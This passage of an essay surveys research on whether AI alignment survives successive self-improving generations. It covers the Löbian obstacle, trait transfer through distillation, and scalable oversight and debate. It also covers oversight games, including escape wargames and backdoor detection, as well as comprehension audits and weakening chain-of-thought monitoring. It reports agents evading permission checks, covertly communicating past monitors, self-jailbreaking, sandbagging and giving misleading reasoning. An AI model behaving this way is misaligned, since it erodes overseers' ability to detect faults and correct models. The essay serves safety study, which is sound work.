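4. But □C → X is just what C states, so T has now proved C. It follows that □C holds, and by line 3 T proves X.

Now let X be "it is safe to switch off the hospital's power". To approve its successor, the agent needs □X → X for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that switching off the power is safe, and likewise every other action. An agent that trusts everything T proves can therefore prove that any action is safe, while an agent that doesn't can't approve a successor that uses T. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to form trust the Löbian obstacle. An agent that rewrites its own code has the same problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency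 and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such an agent cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound.

One way round the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker logical system. For example, set theory can prove that the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true, so an agent that uses set theory can approve a successor that uses arithmetic. That successor must then give any successor of its own a still weaker system. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the result as a sequence of agents with successively weaker logical theories, which is roughly the opposite of self-improvement. *Paradoxes of rational agency* cites two constructions that avoid this decline. Each produces an endless line of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. But these are mathematical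 existence results, and nobody has turned them into a method for building useful AI.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares named the wider problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had trouble writing characters much cleverer than himself. Anyone who could predict exactly what a cleverer agent would do would be at least as clever as that agent. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict losing. Similarly, people who build AI more capable than themselves have to justify confidence in its results without knowing what actions it will take. They face this problem even if no one in the process uses formal proofs.

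### What changes when agents reason with probabilities

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, eased the problem by replacing proof with probability. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or refuted, and revises them as it computes for longer. The probabilities behave like prices in a betting market: no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. A consequence is that the inductor learns to trust its future self. If Pₙ(X) is the probability it gives to X on day n, then for a later day m, roughly,

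Pₙ(X | Pₘ(X) ≥ p) ≳ p.

If it learns that it will later consider X at least 90% likely, it already considers X about 90% likely. It can do this without having proved that its later self is right, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

The guarantee holds only in the limit, with no useful bound on when the trust becomes sound, and the known algorithm is far too slow to run on anything of interest. It also concerns beliefs about mathematics, while the main worry about successors is what they will try to do. And it doesn't cover a successor with a new design, because the later self runs the same algorithm for longer.

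*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to the question of goals and credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not affect agents that reason with probabilities. But Armstrong did not show that such agents keep their properties over time. The paper sketches basic results of that kind, so far only for idealised agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value.

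A trained neural network is even further from the theory, because it acts without first needing a proof and its developers release it without one. Löb's theorem therefore does not stop a network from building a trustworthy successor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* noted in 2014 that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning instead of logic, and that a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than a statistical calculation because it has to assume prior probabilities. But the obstacle also affects agents other than theorem-provers. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent when their agents can reason about themselves, and proposes logics that avoid this.

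The theorem does not apply to neural networks, but an analogous problem remains. A model that judges its successor by its own standards will not catch a fault in those standards, so agreement between the two models is weak evidence that either is right. Being outside the theorem's scope also provides no guarantee in place of a proof. Whether good behaviour passes on is therefore an empirical question, answered by measuring how often it does.

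### Two models of inheritance

Suppose that each generation has a chance p of losing alignment and that nothing ever restores it. The chance that the line is still aligned after n generations is

aₙ = (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each generation loses 1% of the good behaviour it inherits, 82% remains after 20 generations, but if each loses 5%, only 36% remains. Keeping 90% over 20 generations would require a loss of about 0.5% each time. If improvement comes in a thousand small updates instead of 20 big releases, keeping 90% requires a loss of no more than about 0.01% per update.

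These figures assume that each generation succeeds or fails independently, so they are not forecasts. If the 5% instead represents doubt about whether a method of passing on alignment works at all, the method would either work every time or fail at the first attempt, and the chance after 20 generations would still be 95%. The true chance probably lies between 36% and 95%, unless the task gets harder as the systems become more capable, in which case even 36% could be too high.

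Now add repair. If a generation has lost alignment, let there be a chance r that the next one regains it:

aₙ₊₁ = (1 − p)aₙ + r(1 − aₙ).

The share settles where losses and repairs balance, at r / (p + r). With 5% loss (p) and 50% repair (r), that is 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91%, and the share gets very close to this level within four or five generations. Without repair, even a small loss rate eventually eliminates all alignment.

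| Loss per generation | Repair per generation | Aligned at generation 20 | Aligned throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 82% | 82% |
| 5% | none | 36% | 36% |
| 5% | 50% | 91% | 36% |
| 5% | 10% | 68% | 36% |
| 5% | 50%, then a fifth less each time | 51% | 36% |
| 5% | 50%, but one loss in ten is permanent | 84% | 36% |

Repair does not prevent the first lapse, so with a 5% loss rate there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 generations is misaligned, whatever the repair rate (last column). At 50% repair, a lapse lasts two generations on average. That may be tolerable for systems below the danger threshold, but above it a single misaligned generation could cause harm that later repair would not undo. The 91% is therefore reassuring only if people can contain a misaligned generation while they repair it.

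### Christiano's claim about self-correction

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people notice and correct its mistakes, and he argues that such systems tend to correct their own flaws. A nearly corrigible system would help people find its remaining faults, and would build successors that do the same. Developers would therefore not need to make the first system perfectly corrigible, because if it were close enough, later generations would become more corrigible on their own.

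This idea explains how a repair rate of 50% could arise, but it also implies that the rate depends on how far the system has strayed. A slightly flawed system helps with the repair, whereas a badly flawed one may resist it or hide the fault, so its repair rate could be close to zero. The last row of the table shows a simple version of this. If just one loss in ten is permanent, 84% of lines are aligned at generation 20, but the share no longer levels off, falling to 58% at generation 100 and eventually to zero. Christiano's argument therefore works only if large lapses are extremely rare and small ones are repaired.

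Repair also has two parts, finding a fault and fixing it. If people and their AI assistants notice half of all lapses and fix every one they notice, the repair rate is 50%. If models get better at recognising tests and the share noticed drops to 10%, the repair rate drops to 10%, even if they still fix every one they notice. Such a decline matters quickly. In the row where repair loses a fifth of its effectiveness each generation, the aligned share is down to 51% by generation 20 and still falling.

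### How traits pass through training data

The models take the loss rate as given. Experiments on distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", show some of the ways traits pass from one model to another. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that traits can pass through data that seems unrelated to them, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher that it loved a particular animal, such as wolves, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers, trained a student on 10,000 of the rest, and asked the student for its favourite animal.

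In one test by Nief and colleagues, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. It fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, and preferences for some other animals, such as dolphins, did not transfer at all. The effect also depended on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The effect faded when the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel for passing on behaviour. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them, so it is hard to say whether the effect depends on LoRA there too.

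Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested a trait that matters more than a harmless fondness for wolves, and they used more realistic data. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. One tended to accept a risk of harm to people to meet an objective, and the other tended to avoid it. Both answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that every version could solve. They trained smaller models from different families on those answers, then tested the smaller models on management decisions in which reaching a goal would put people at risk.

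One teacher avoided harm in 25% of these decisions and the other in 56%. Students from the Qwen2.5 family avoided it in 31% when trained on the first teacher's answers and in 59% when trained on the second's. For students from IBM's Granite family, the figures were 28% and 52%. Most of the difference between the teachers therefore passed to the students, even though the students were trained only on correct answers to exam questions. The effect was weaker with teachers from another family, Mistral, and almost disappeared in one pairing.

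Ordinary tests would not have revealed the difference between the teachers, which is the most worrying detail for the safety of successors. The teachers scored about the same on general knowledge and were about equally likely to refuse harmful requests, and the students' refusals showed no consistent pattern. A developer who relied on refusal tests could approve the parent and the child without detecting the trait in either.

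Filtering helps only partly. About 2% of the positions in the answers were "divergence tokens", word fragments on which the two teachers would have differed. When Tang and Yen left these out of training, the gap between the students shrank from 28 percentage points to 20 in one family and from 23 to 10 in the other. Having another model rewrite the answers did not eliminate the effect. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also finds that the signal is concentrated, with five tokens per answer carrying about 70% of it. But in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the measured strength of a hidden trait rose from 2.0 with 10,000 examples to 8.5 with 60,000, and leaving out the first divergence token in each example only reduced the 8.5 to 7.1. This suggests that adding more data may not dilute a flaw.

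In another of Tang and Yen's experiments, the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored them. Students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often, by 7 percentage points in one family and 9 in the other. A model can therefore pass on its disposition by grading its successor's work, even if it writes none of the data.

The same channel carries good traits. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher became more careful than before training, and the case for controllable late systems depends on this kind of transfer. They also became somewhat less willing to take the practical option when only property was at stake, so part of what they inherited was general caution. The channel does not favour good traits over bad ones, so any advantage for good behaviour has to come from the developers who choose the teacher.

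### Losing good behaviour without a bad teacher

Safety can also decline when no model in the process has a bad trait to pass on. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves through experience. They looked for "misevolution", or self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended, in the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to do a job).

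One study of changes in the weights tested models that set themselves coding problems and learn by solving them. Safety scores fell in every model, although the training data the models generated contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual in the two models followed through 200 training steps.

Memory alone was enough to change behaviour. An agent built on a large coding model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a set of programming tasks three times and kept notes on what had succeeded, while its weights stayed fixed. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the tasks and 54.4% afterwards, with its notes in view. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent stayed safe for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned that refunds bring good ratings. A constant loss rate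 per generation describes neither a slow slide nor a sudden collapse very well, and occasional tests are more likely to miss a sudden collapse.

The workflow experiment shows how selection can do damage even when the selected method looks harmless. An automatic search for better ways to write code settled on producing three answers and combining them into one. The combining step favoured more detailed answers, and a more detailed answer to a harmful request is often more harmful. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

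Ordinary training in reasoning can have a similar effect. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, examined models that developers had trained further on mathematics or programming. The original models refused nearly all harmful requests, but the versions with extra training complied with most of them. These versions still labelled at least 95% of the same requests as unsafe when asked to classify them. In their written reasoning, they often justified complying, for example by supposing that the person asking had a good motive. A successor can therefore keep its parent's knowledge of right and wrong and still act differently, so questions about its principles are a poor test of its behaviour. The training data in such studies also contains very little harmful material. A keyword search flagged only 1.5% of the 10,000 reasoning examples used in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment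 via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), and nearly all of those were ordinary science.

### How well repair works

Yong and Bach report the most encouraging repair. Adding as few as 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety during training brought refusals back above 95%, with little or no loss of reasoning skill. *Safety Tax* (2025) also finds that later safety training can restore refusals, but it reduced reasoning accuracy, and the method that restored refusals better reduced accuracy more. A developer who is behind in a race will be tempted to skip safety training that reduces accuracy.

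Shao and colleagues had less success. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering just over a quarter of what it had lost. Adding a safety prompt to the workflow reversed about a fifth of the increase in successful attacks. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original score. These were simple first attempts, mostly a sentence or two of instructions, so they are weak evidence of the best a well-funded team could do.

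Tang and Yen's result is harder to dismiss. They gave their students standard safety training after distillation. Training on comparisons between better and worse answers made all the students more careful but did not remove the inherited difference, as students of the harm-accepting teacher remained less careful than students of the unmodified one. Training the students to imitate safe answers instead made them less careful.

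Repair seems to work well for faults that people know about and can measure, such as failing to refuse harmful requests. In all these experiments, the researchers had a test that showed the fault and knew its cause. Christiano's argument has to hold in the harder case, where nobody knows what is wrong and the flawed system is helping to look for the fault. None of these studies tested whether a slightly flawed model helps to find its own flaws, although AI already helps to repair alignment failures.

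### From small loops to a laboratory

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research up to September 2026 and compares self-improvement to evolution, with variation, selection and inheritance. For example, a coding agent that gets round a permission check once has made a local mistake. If it saves the trick as a skill, scores well with it and reuses it, and a later model trains on the results, the mistake becomes hereditary. Deleting the original no longer helps, because its descendants have their own copies.

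Suppose two candidate updates have harmful-action rates of 10% and 30%. Choosing at random gives an average of 20%, but a developer who always picks the one with the better task score may end up with the 30% one every time. How often good behaviour is lost therefore depends on how developers choose among successors as well as on how those successors are produced. If the judge that evaluates the candidates also evolves, its blind spots can grow along with the faults it misses.

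In some of the newer results that Gong and colleagues cite, agents with false memories of having been given permission took unauthorised actions. Other agents, whose weights never changed, developed hidden ways to communicate and leaked confidential information despite explicit rules and monitoring of their messages. The researchers caution that many of the studies they review show how a system can fail, but not that failures accumulate over successive rounds of self-improvement. Similar faults in several descendants do not prove inheritance either, since the same bad influence may have affected each of them. Gong and colleagues also leave open whether updates that are safe one at a time stay safe in combination.

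These experiments differ from practice at a leading laboratory in ways that mostly make the loops look worse. The student and self-trained models are generally small, and some of the self-trained ones were base models, which had not yet had their main safety training. Experimenters put in bad traits on purpose, or left out the safety training that a laboratory would normally add afterwards. A laboratory also usually trains a major new model largely from scratch, on a great deal of human writing, and then teaches it to behave well again. Today's models therefore behave well more because people retrain good behaviour each time than because they inherit it from earlier models. This is a considerable protection, but it weakens as AI takes over that work.

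The studies otherwise closely resemble what laboratories do. Laboratories use models to write training data, grade answers and write code, and Tang and Yen's results directly concern the first two. But laboratories use far more generated data than 60,000 examples, and their models are better at recognising tests than the models in these studies.

Gong and colleagues recommend comparing two matched lines of systems, one that keeps updating and one with a chosen kind of update frozen, and judging both with the same fixed tests. Small self-improvement loops suit this comparison because researchers can run them hundreds of times. A laboratory cannot rely on such repetition to learn how often its own systems fail to pass on good behaviour. If successions were independent, the laboratory would need 59 in a row without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 5% with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule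 out 1%.

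## Whether people can judge the work of AI more capable than they are

A laboratory that cannot watch hundreds of successions has to inspect each successor and the work that went into it. Inspection is straightforward while the inspectors know more about the work than the AI that did it, but in the late stage they will know less. People use the word "control" for several different abilities, and how much control the inspectors would then keep depends on which one is meant.

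### Approval, understanding and reversal

People can control a step in AI research by requiring that someone approve it before it happens, by understanding what it does and why well enough to notice if it is wrong, or by being able to undo it afterwards. A manager can approve a change she hasn't read, an engineer can understand a change he has no power to stop, and almost anyone can restore a backup without knowing what went wrong.

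In Conitzer's example, a bail judge sees that an opaque program has labeled a defendant "high-risk". The judge has full power of approval, since nobody goes to jail without the judge's signature. But the judge doesn't know what the label is based on and so has nothing to weigh against it, and a judge who always follows the label has no real influence on the decision. Conitzer gives no data on how often real judges overrule such programs. The judge also has some power of reversal, since a court can release the defendant later, though it can't undo the months already spent in jail. Even this power is hard to use well, because a defendant in jail has no chance to show that he would have turned up for trial.

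Rules for AI research often require only approval. A 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, said that no AI should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) support this rule but argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. They point out that Anthropic describes Claude as "leading" research when Claude does most of the work from a broad request and a person supervises, corrects and approves it. The person can do all of that without understanding the result.

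An approval step has some use even when people don't understand what they are approving, so calling it "meaningless" goes slightly too far. It slows the process down, records who agreed to what, and lets people halt everything for reasons unrelated to the step itself. But people who don't understand a step can't tell whether it is good or bad.

Developers can easily undo a change to a line of code, but undoing a change to a trained model is much harder. Bodkin and colleagues note that if a flaw in the training software affects the model, the developer has to retrain it, and may never detect the flaw. If the model has helped build a successor by then, the developer has to replace both models.

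### Three levels of outcome

Conitzer sorts the outcomes his working group had in mind into three levels. At the first, AI is a much more powerful version of what exists today. It hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily, but affects the physical world only through the kinds of connection that already exist. At the second, AI acts widely and directly in the physical world, perhaps building and running robot factories and sending out space probes, but still reasons in terms people can follow. At the third, it thinks in concepts people cannot grasp.

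Conitzer compares people at the third level to a dog whose owner is deciding whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner before its walk, but that doesn't help the owner choose a country. Even after the move, the dog will have little idea of what happened or what the alternative was. An AI that sincerely wanted useful human feedback would have the same difficulty getting it.

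The three kinds of control fail at different levels:

| Outcome | Approval | Understanding | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's AI made much stronger | Possible, if people can keep up | Possible, but slow | Good for software, poor for leaked secrets or copied weights |
| AI acts widely in the physical world, intelligibly | Possible for major plans | Possible, but slow | Often lost once AI has built or launched something |
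| AI beyond human concepts | A formality | Lost | Perhaps possible, but nobody knows when to use it |

People start to lose the ability to reverse outcomes at the first level, because some, such as the theft of a secret, can't be undone. In principle, people can still understand the AI's work until the third level. At that level they don't understand enough to correct the AI, so the premise that late systems are controllable is false there unless some substitute for understanding works. People can keep approving every step at any level, however little they understand, so their approval is weak evidence that they are in charge.

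Some people reply that the third level is impossible because human intelligence is universal, meaning that people can eventually understand anything, even if slowly. Unlike dogs, people have writing, mathematics and computers, which have let them understand a great deal that nobody could hold in their head. Conitzer is unsure. He suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people can understand intuitively, although they can predict the result of any given experiment. He imagines an alien that can similarly predict any experiment in Newtonian mechanics but has so little feel for the subject that it could never think of the wheel.

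Even if the universality reply is correct, people have less control than it suggests. Suppose a good physicist needs five years to understand something an AI devised in an afternoon. Either the project waits five years, or somebody approves the AI's work without understanding it. Being able to understand anything eventually helps people control AI only if the project can wait until they do, and pressure from a competitor may prevent that.

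### Debate and weak supervisors

Scalable oversight refers to methods by which people, or weaker AI, judge the work of stronger AI. One of the best known is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two strong AIs argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Suppose an AI has written 40,000 lines of code and one debater claims that all of it is harmless. If the other replies that a particular line switches off a safety test, the judge has to read only that line to settle the dispute.

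The method relies on flaws being easier to recognise than to find. Finding a well-hidden flaw may take as much skill as hiding it, but a much less skilled judge may be able to see it once somebody has pointed it out. This works only if the dispute comes down to something the judge can check, and at Conitzer's third level it might not. The debaters must also really compete. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, warn that advanced AIs might collaborate to deceive the judge, or might be better at arguing for some positions than for others, regardless of which are true.

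In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more direct method called weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weak model labels examples and a strong model learns from those labels, mistakes included. They hoped that the strong model could already do the task and would need the labels only to learn which task people want. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was clearly better than the weak model but below GPT-4's original ability.

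That experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Engels and colleagues cite later work that analyses the method mathematically and extends it to models that process images. They also cite studies of debate in which a judge became more accurate by interacting with a stronger AI. But as of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production.

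### How well oversight works across a gap in ability

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap grows. They had language models play games in which one player, the overseer, tries to stop the other from getting away with something. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the overseer's rating is E₁ and the opponent's is E₂, the overseer's chance of winning is

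P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

An overseer 400 points behind therefore wins one game in eleven.

They then compared skill at each game with general ability, for which they used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill to stay flat until a model is bright enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, then level off when there is nothing left to learn, as it does in noughts and crosses. A simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. In the four games meant to resemble oversight, they estimated the overseer's chance of success against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability:

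| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who gains more skill from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with fellow villagers, which player is secretly killing them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
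| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge who tosses a coin would win half the time, so the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, so their lower success rates don't show that those forms of oversight are worse than debate.

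These rates also come from lines fitted to the results and assume that the lines continue. For Backdoor Code, the estimate is much more pessimistic than the game results, in which even the strongest opponents hardly ever beat the weakest overseers more than half the time. Stronger models did better in that game because more of their backdoors worked, not because they disguised them better. In Wargames, another language model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so success depended partly on that model's judgement of what was plausible. A scientist called Dr Anya Sharma appeared in 12% of the stories, although the instructions didn't mention her. It would be a mistake to quote 9.4% as the chance of containing a real AI.

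More encouragingly, greater general ability made models better overseers in Debate and Wargames but hardly improved them as opponents. If that holds for real oversight, a developer can strengthen its oversight by using more capable overseers, provided it has good reason to trust them.

### Chains of overseers

Nested oversight tries to cross a large gap in several small steps. People oversee a slightly stronger AI, and if they are satisfied with it, that AI oversees a stronger one, and so on up the chain. Engels and colleagues assume that the whole chain fails if any step does. In the simplest version of their model, where general ability improves both players equally, let g be the total gap in points and n the number of steps. Let a be the overseer's advantage, meaning how many points ahead the overseer would be against an opponent of equal general ability. The chance that the chain succeeds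 is then

P = [1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400))]ⁿ.

For a gap of 1,000 points, the formula gives:

| Overseer's advantage | One step | Two steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 300 points | 1.7% | 5.8% | 10.7% |
| 600 points | 9.1% | 41% | 62% |

Breaking the capability gap between overseers and AI into steps can help enormously if problems are easier to catch than to hide. Otherwise, more steps only add chances to fail. The case for nested oversight therefore depends on whether overseers have an advantage in the tasks that matter, and the four games suggest that this varies a good deal from task to task.

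The model also assumes that an AI that passes inspection can be relied on to inspect the next one. This is the inductive step from the argument about inheritance, and it is no easier to justify here. An AI that is honest about its own code could still be careless about its successor's. Engels and colleagues add that errors at different steps may depend on each other, which could make a real chain better or worse than the formula implies.

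Repeating the process adds to the risk. One measure of this risk is the "control half-life", the time until the chance of still being in control falls to 50%. If each round of oversight has a 10% chance of failing permanently, the half-life is between six and seven rounds. That is more than six years if a round takes a year, but less than two months if it takes a week.

### How closely people read AI-written code

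Games between models leave out the people at the bottom of the chain. Researchers working on scalable oversight mostly worried that AI would eventually produce work no expert could follow. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could defeat human oversight long before then. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and an Anthropic employee who describes having days when everything breaks and no longer knowing why. Presumably both could read the code if they had time.

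Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose to 2.83 times its earlier level. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, comments per line would have fallen to about 35% of their earlier level. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with visible traces of AI, and to 46% for other changes. The figures for code and comments cover somewhat different groups of changes, so the close match is partly luck. But the decline is roughly what one would expect if people had a fixed amount of attention to spread over nearly three times as much code.

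The share of changes that a person reviewed at all fell much less. It stayed at about 80% for changes without visible AI use. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with visible AI use, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to projects with more contributors. The share was lowest for accounts that submitted changes in bulk, at less than 30% by the end. Overall, people kept approving changes but paid less attention to them.

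Fewer comments don't prove that people understand less. The code may contain fewer mistakes, automatic checks may catch them before a person looks, and the line counts include automatically generated files that nobody would normally read. The projects are also public, whereas the most capable AI is developed in private. The data count AI use only where it left a trace, which was in 17% of submitted changes by the end, so some of the "other" code probably came from AI too.

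### What people learn when AI does the work

The volume of AI work would be easier to handle if people kept the ability to examine anything that looked suspicious. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people keep that ability. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

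The programmers with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 and weren't significantly faster. That gap is about 15% of the marks, although Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%, and Anthropic reports averages of 50% with the assistant and 67% without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill an overseer most needs. Shen and Tamkin think those without the assistant learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming and so had no commercial reason to want this result.

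Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four people handed over all the coding, finished fastest and averaged 39%. Another four kept asking the AI to check or fix their code and averaged 24%. Seven asked only about concepts, solved the errors themselves and averaged 65%. Two others had the AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the answer, and also did well. These groups are tiny, and people who ask good questions might have scored well anyway. But the results suggest that someone can let AI do the work and still understand it, though this takes up some of the time saved.

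The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people on something new to them, so it doesn't show that experts lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be larger with AI agents, which don't require people to think about what to ask. In their early trials, about 35% of the programmers they had told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. A company that tells its staff to check AI's work without using AI should expect some of them to use it anyway.

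The volume of work an AI produces affects how difficult that work is to judge, because difficulty depends on the reviewer. Someone who has approved a thousand changes without reading them will find the next one harder to judge than someone who read them all. Heavy use of AI may therefore bring forward the point at which its work becomes too difficult to oversee, even if the AI stops improving.

### A gate that tests understanding

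Bodkin and colleagues propose that research should continue only if the people responsible for it understand it. In a comprehension audit, independent examiners choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and call in the people responsible at short notice for something like an oral exam of about ninety minutes. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to explain how it works, why they did it that way and how it can fail.

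If the team fails, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything and force the company to roll back affected releases. The proposal thus connects all three kinds of control, because approval depends on understanding and a serious lack of understanding triggers reversal.

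An invented example in their paper shows what an audit might catch. A team has built software that tests versions of a model and automatically passes the best one on to other teams. The team's leader explains the design fluently and says that a test run that stops early doesn't count. A colleague, asked to show where the code excludes such runs, finds that it instead fills in their missing scores with the median of the other runs. A version whose run crashed could have been chosen as the best, and nobody in the room knows whether that has happened. Somebody had reviewed every change to the software, and all the usual measures looked healthy.

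Auditing a random sample of projects takes less work than auditing all of them. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Samples of this size are suited to detecting a general decline in understanding, which is what Bodkin and colleagues mainly want to detect, but poorly suited to finding a single hidden flaw. If one project in 10,000 contains sabotage, 22 random audits have about a 0.2% chance of including it.

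A more basic limitation is that the audits don't require researchers to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody can yet do so reliably. A team could therefore get full marks without being able to say whether the model it has just trained is trustworthy. The audits would protect people's understanding of how they build models, but wouldn't give them an understanding of the models themselves, which they have never had.

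Nobody has yet tried the proposal at a leading laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of examiner time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting setup. That is very little for such a company. The pauses would be a larger burden, and a company in a race would be tempted to make the exam easier.

### When models write down less of their reasoning

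For now, models write out some of their reasoning before they act, which gives people a partial substitute for understanding the models themselves. A weak chess player can learn a lot from a grandmaster who explains each move, though he could never have found the moves himself. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, put their names to a 2025 paper that called this evidence valuable but "fragile".

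OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's written reasoning has become weaker evidence of what it did. OpenAI gave the model tasks and asked a second model about its behavior, for example whether a hint had influenced its answer. The second model usually did much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when it saw only the reasoning, it did worse with GPT-6 Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When Astra wrote more, most of the difference disappeared.

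Some of it remained, however. In one set of health questions, a detail that OpenAI had introduced shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave a plausible justification that appeared independent of that detail, which would have misled readers about why the model answered as it did. OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. As models need less written reasoning, people will have less of it to read.

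The actions themselves became somewhat easier to interpret. A monitor that saw only what the models did and said worked better with Astra than with Sol, in some tests because Astra was more open in its final answers about what had influenced them. Actions are often enough to reveal blatantly destructive behavior, but they are a poor guide to whether a model that did badly at safety research made an honest mistake or held back on purpose, which is what an overseer of self-improving AI would most want to know.

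OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better aligned than Sol and harder to monitor. Both can be true, but a model that writes less also gives a monitor fewer incriminating sentences to find, so fewer warnings are weaker evidence of better behaviour than they would have been for Sol. OpenAI warns that if future models continue the trend, it will soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promises not to accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it doesn't say what the limit is.

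## Letting AI do the alignment research

People can't read everything that AI produces, and models now write down less of their reasoning. One response is to let AI do the safety work too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that already help develop their successors could speed up alignment researchers to the same degree. If they could, safety work might go faster whenever AI research does.

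Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a typical version of the plan in order to criticise it. They work at AISI. In outline, the plan goes like this:

1. People build a first research agent, Agent 0, and confirm that it isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
2. Many copies of Agent N work with people on how to align the next model, Agent N+1.
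3. They combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

With each new generation of models, people hand a little more of the research to AI. The plan relies on induction, like the argument about inheritance, but people can also check the parent model's research, so the plan doesn't depend only on the parent being aligned. It works only if each new model is a small enough advance that its parent can do the research needed to align it.

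### A range where AI is useful but can't take over

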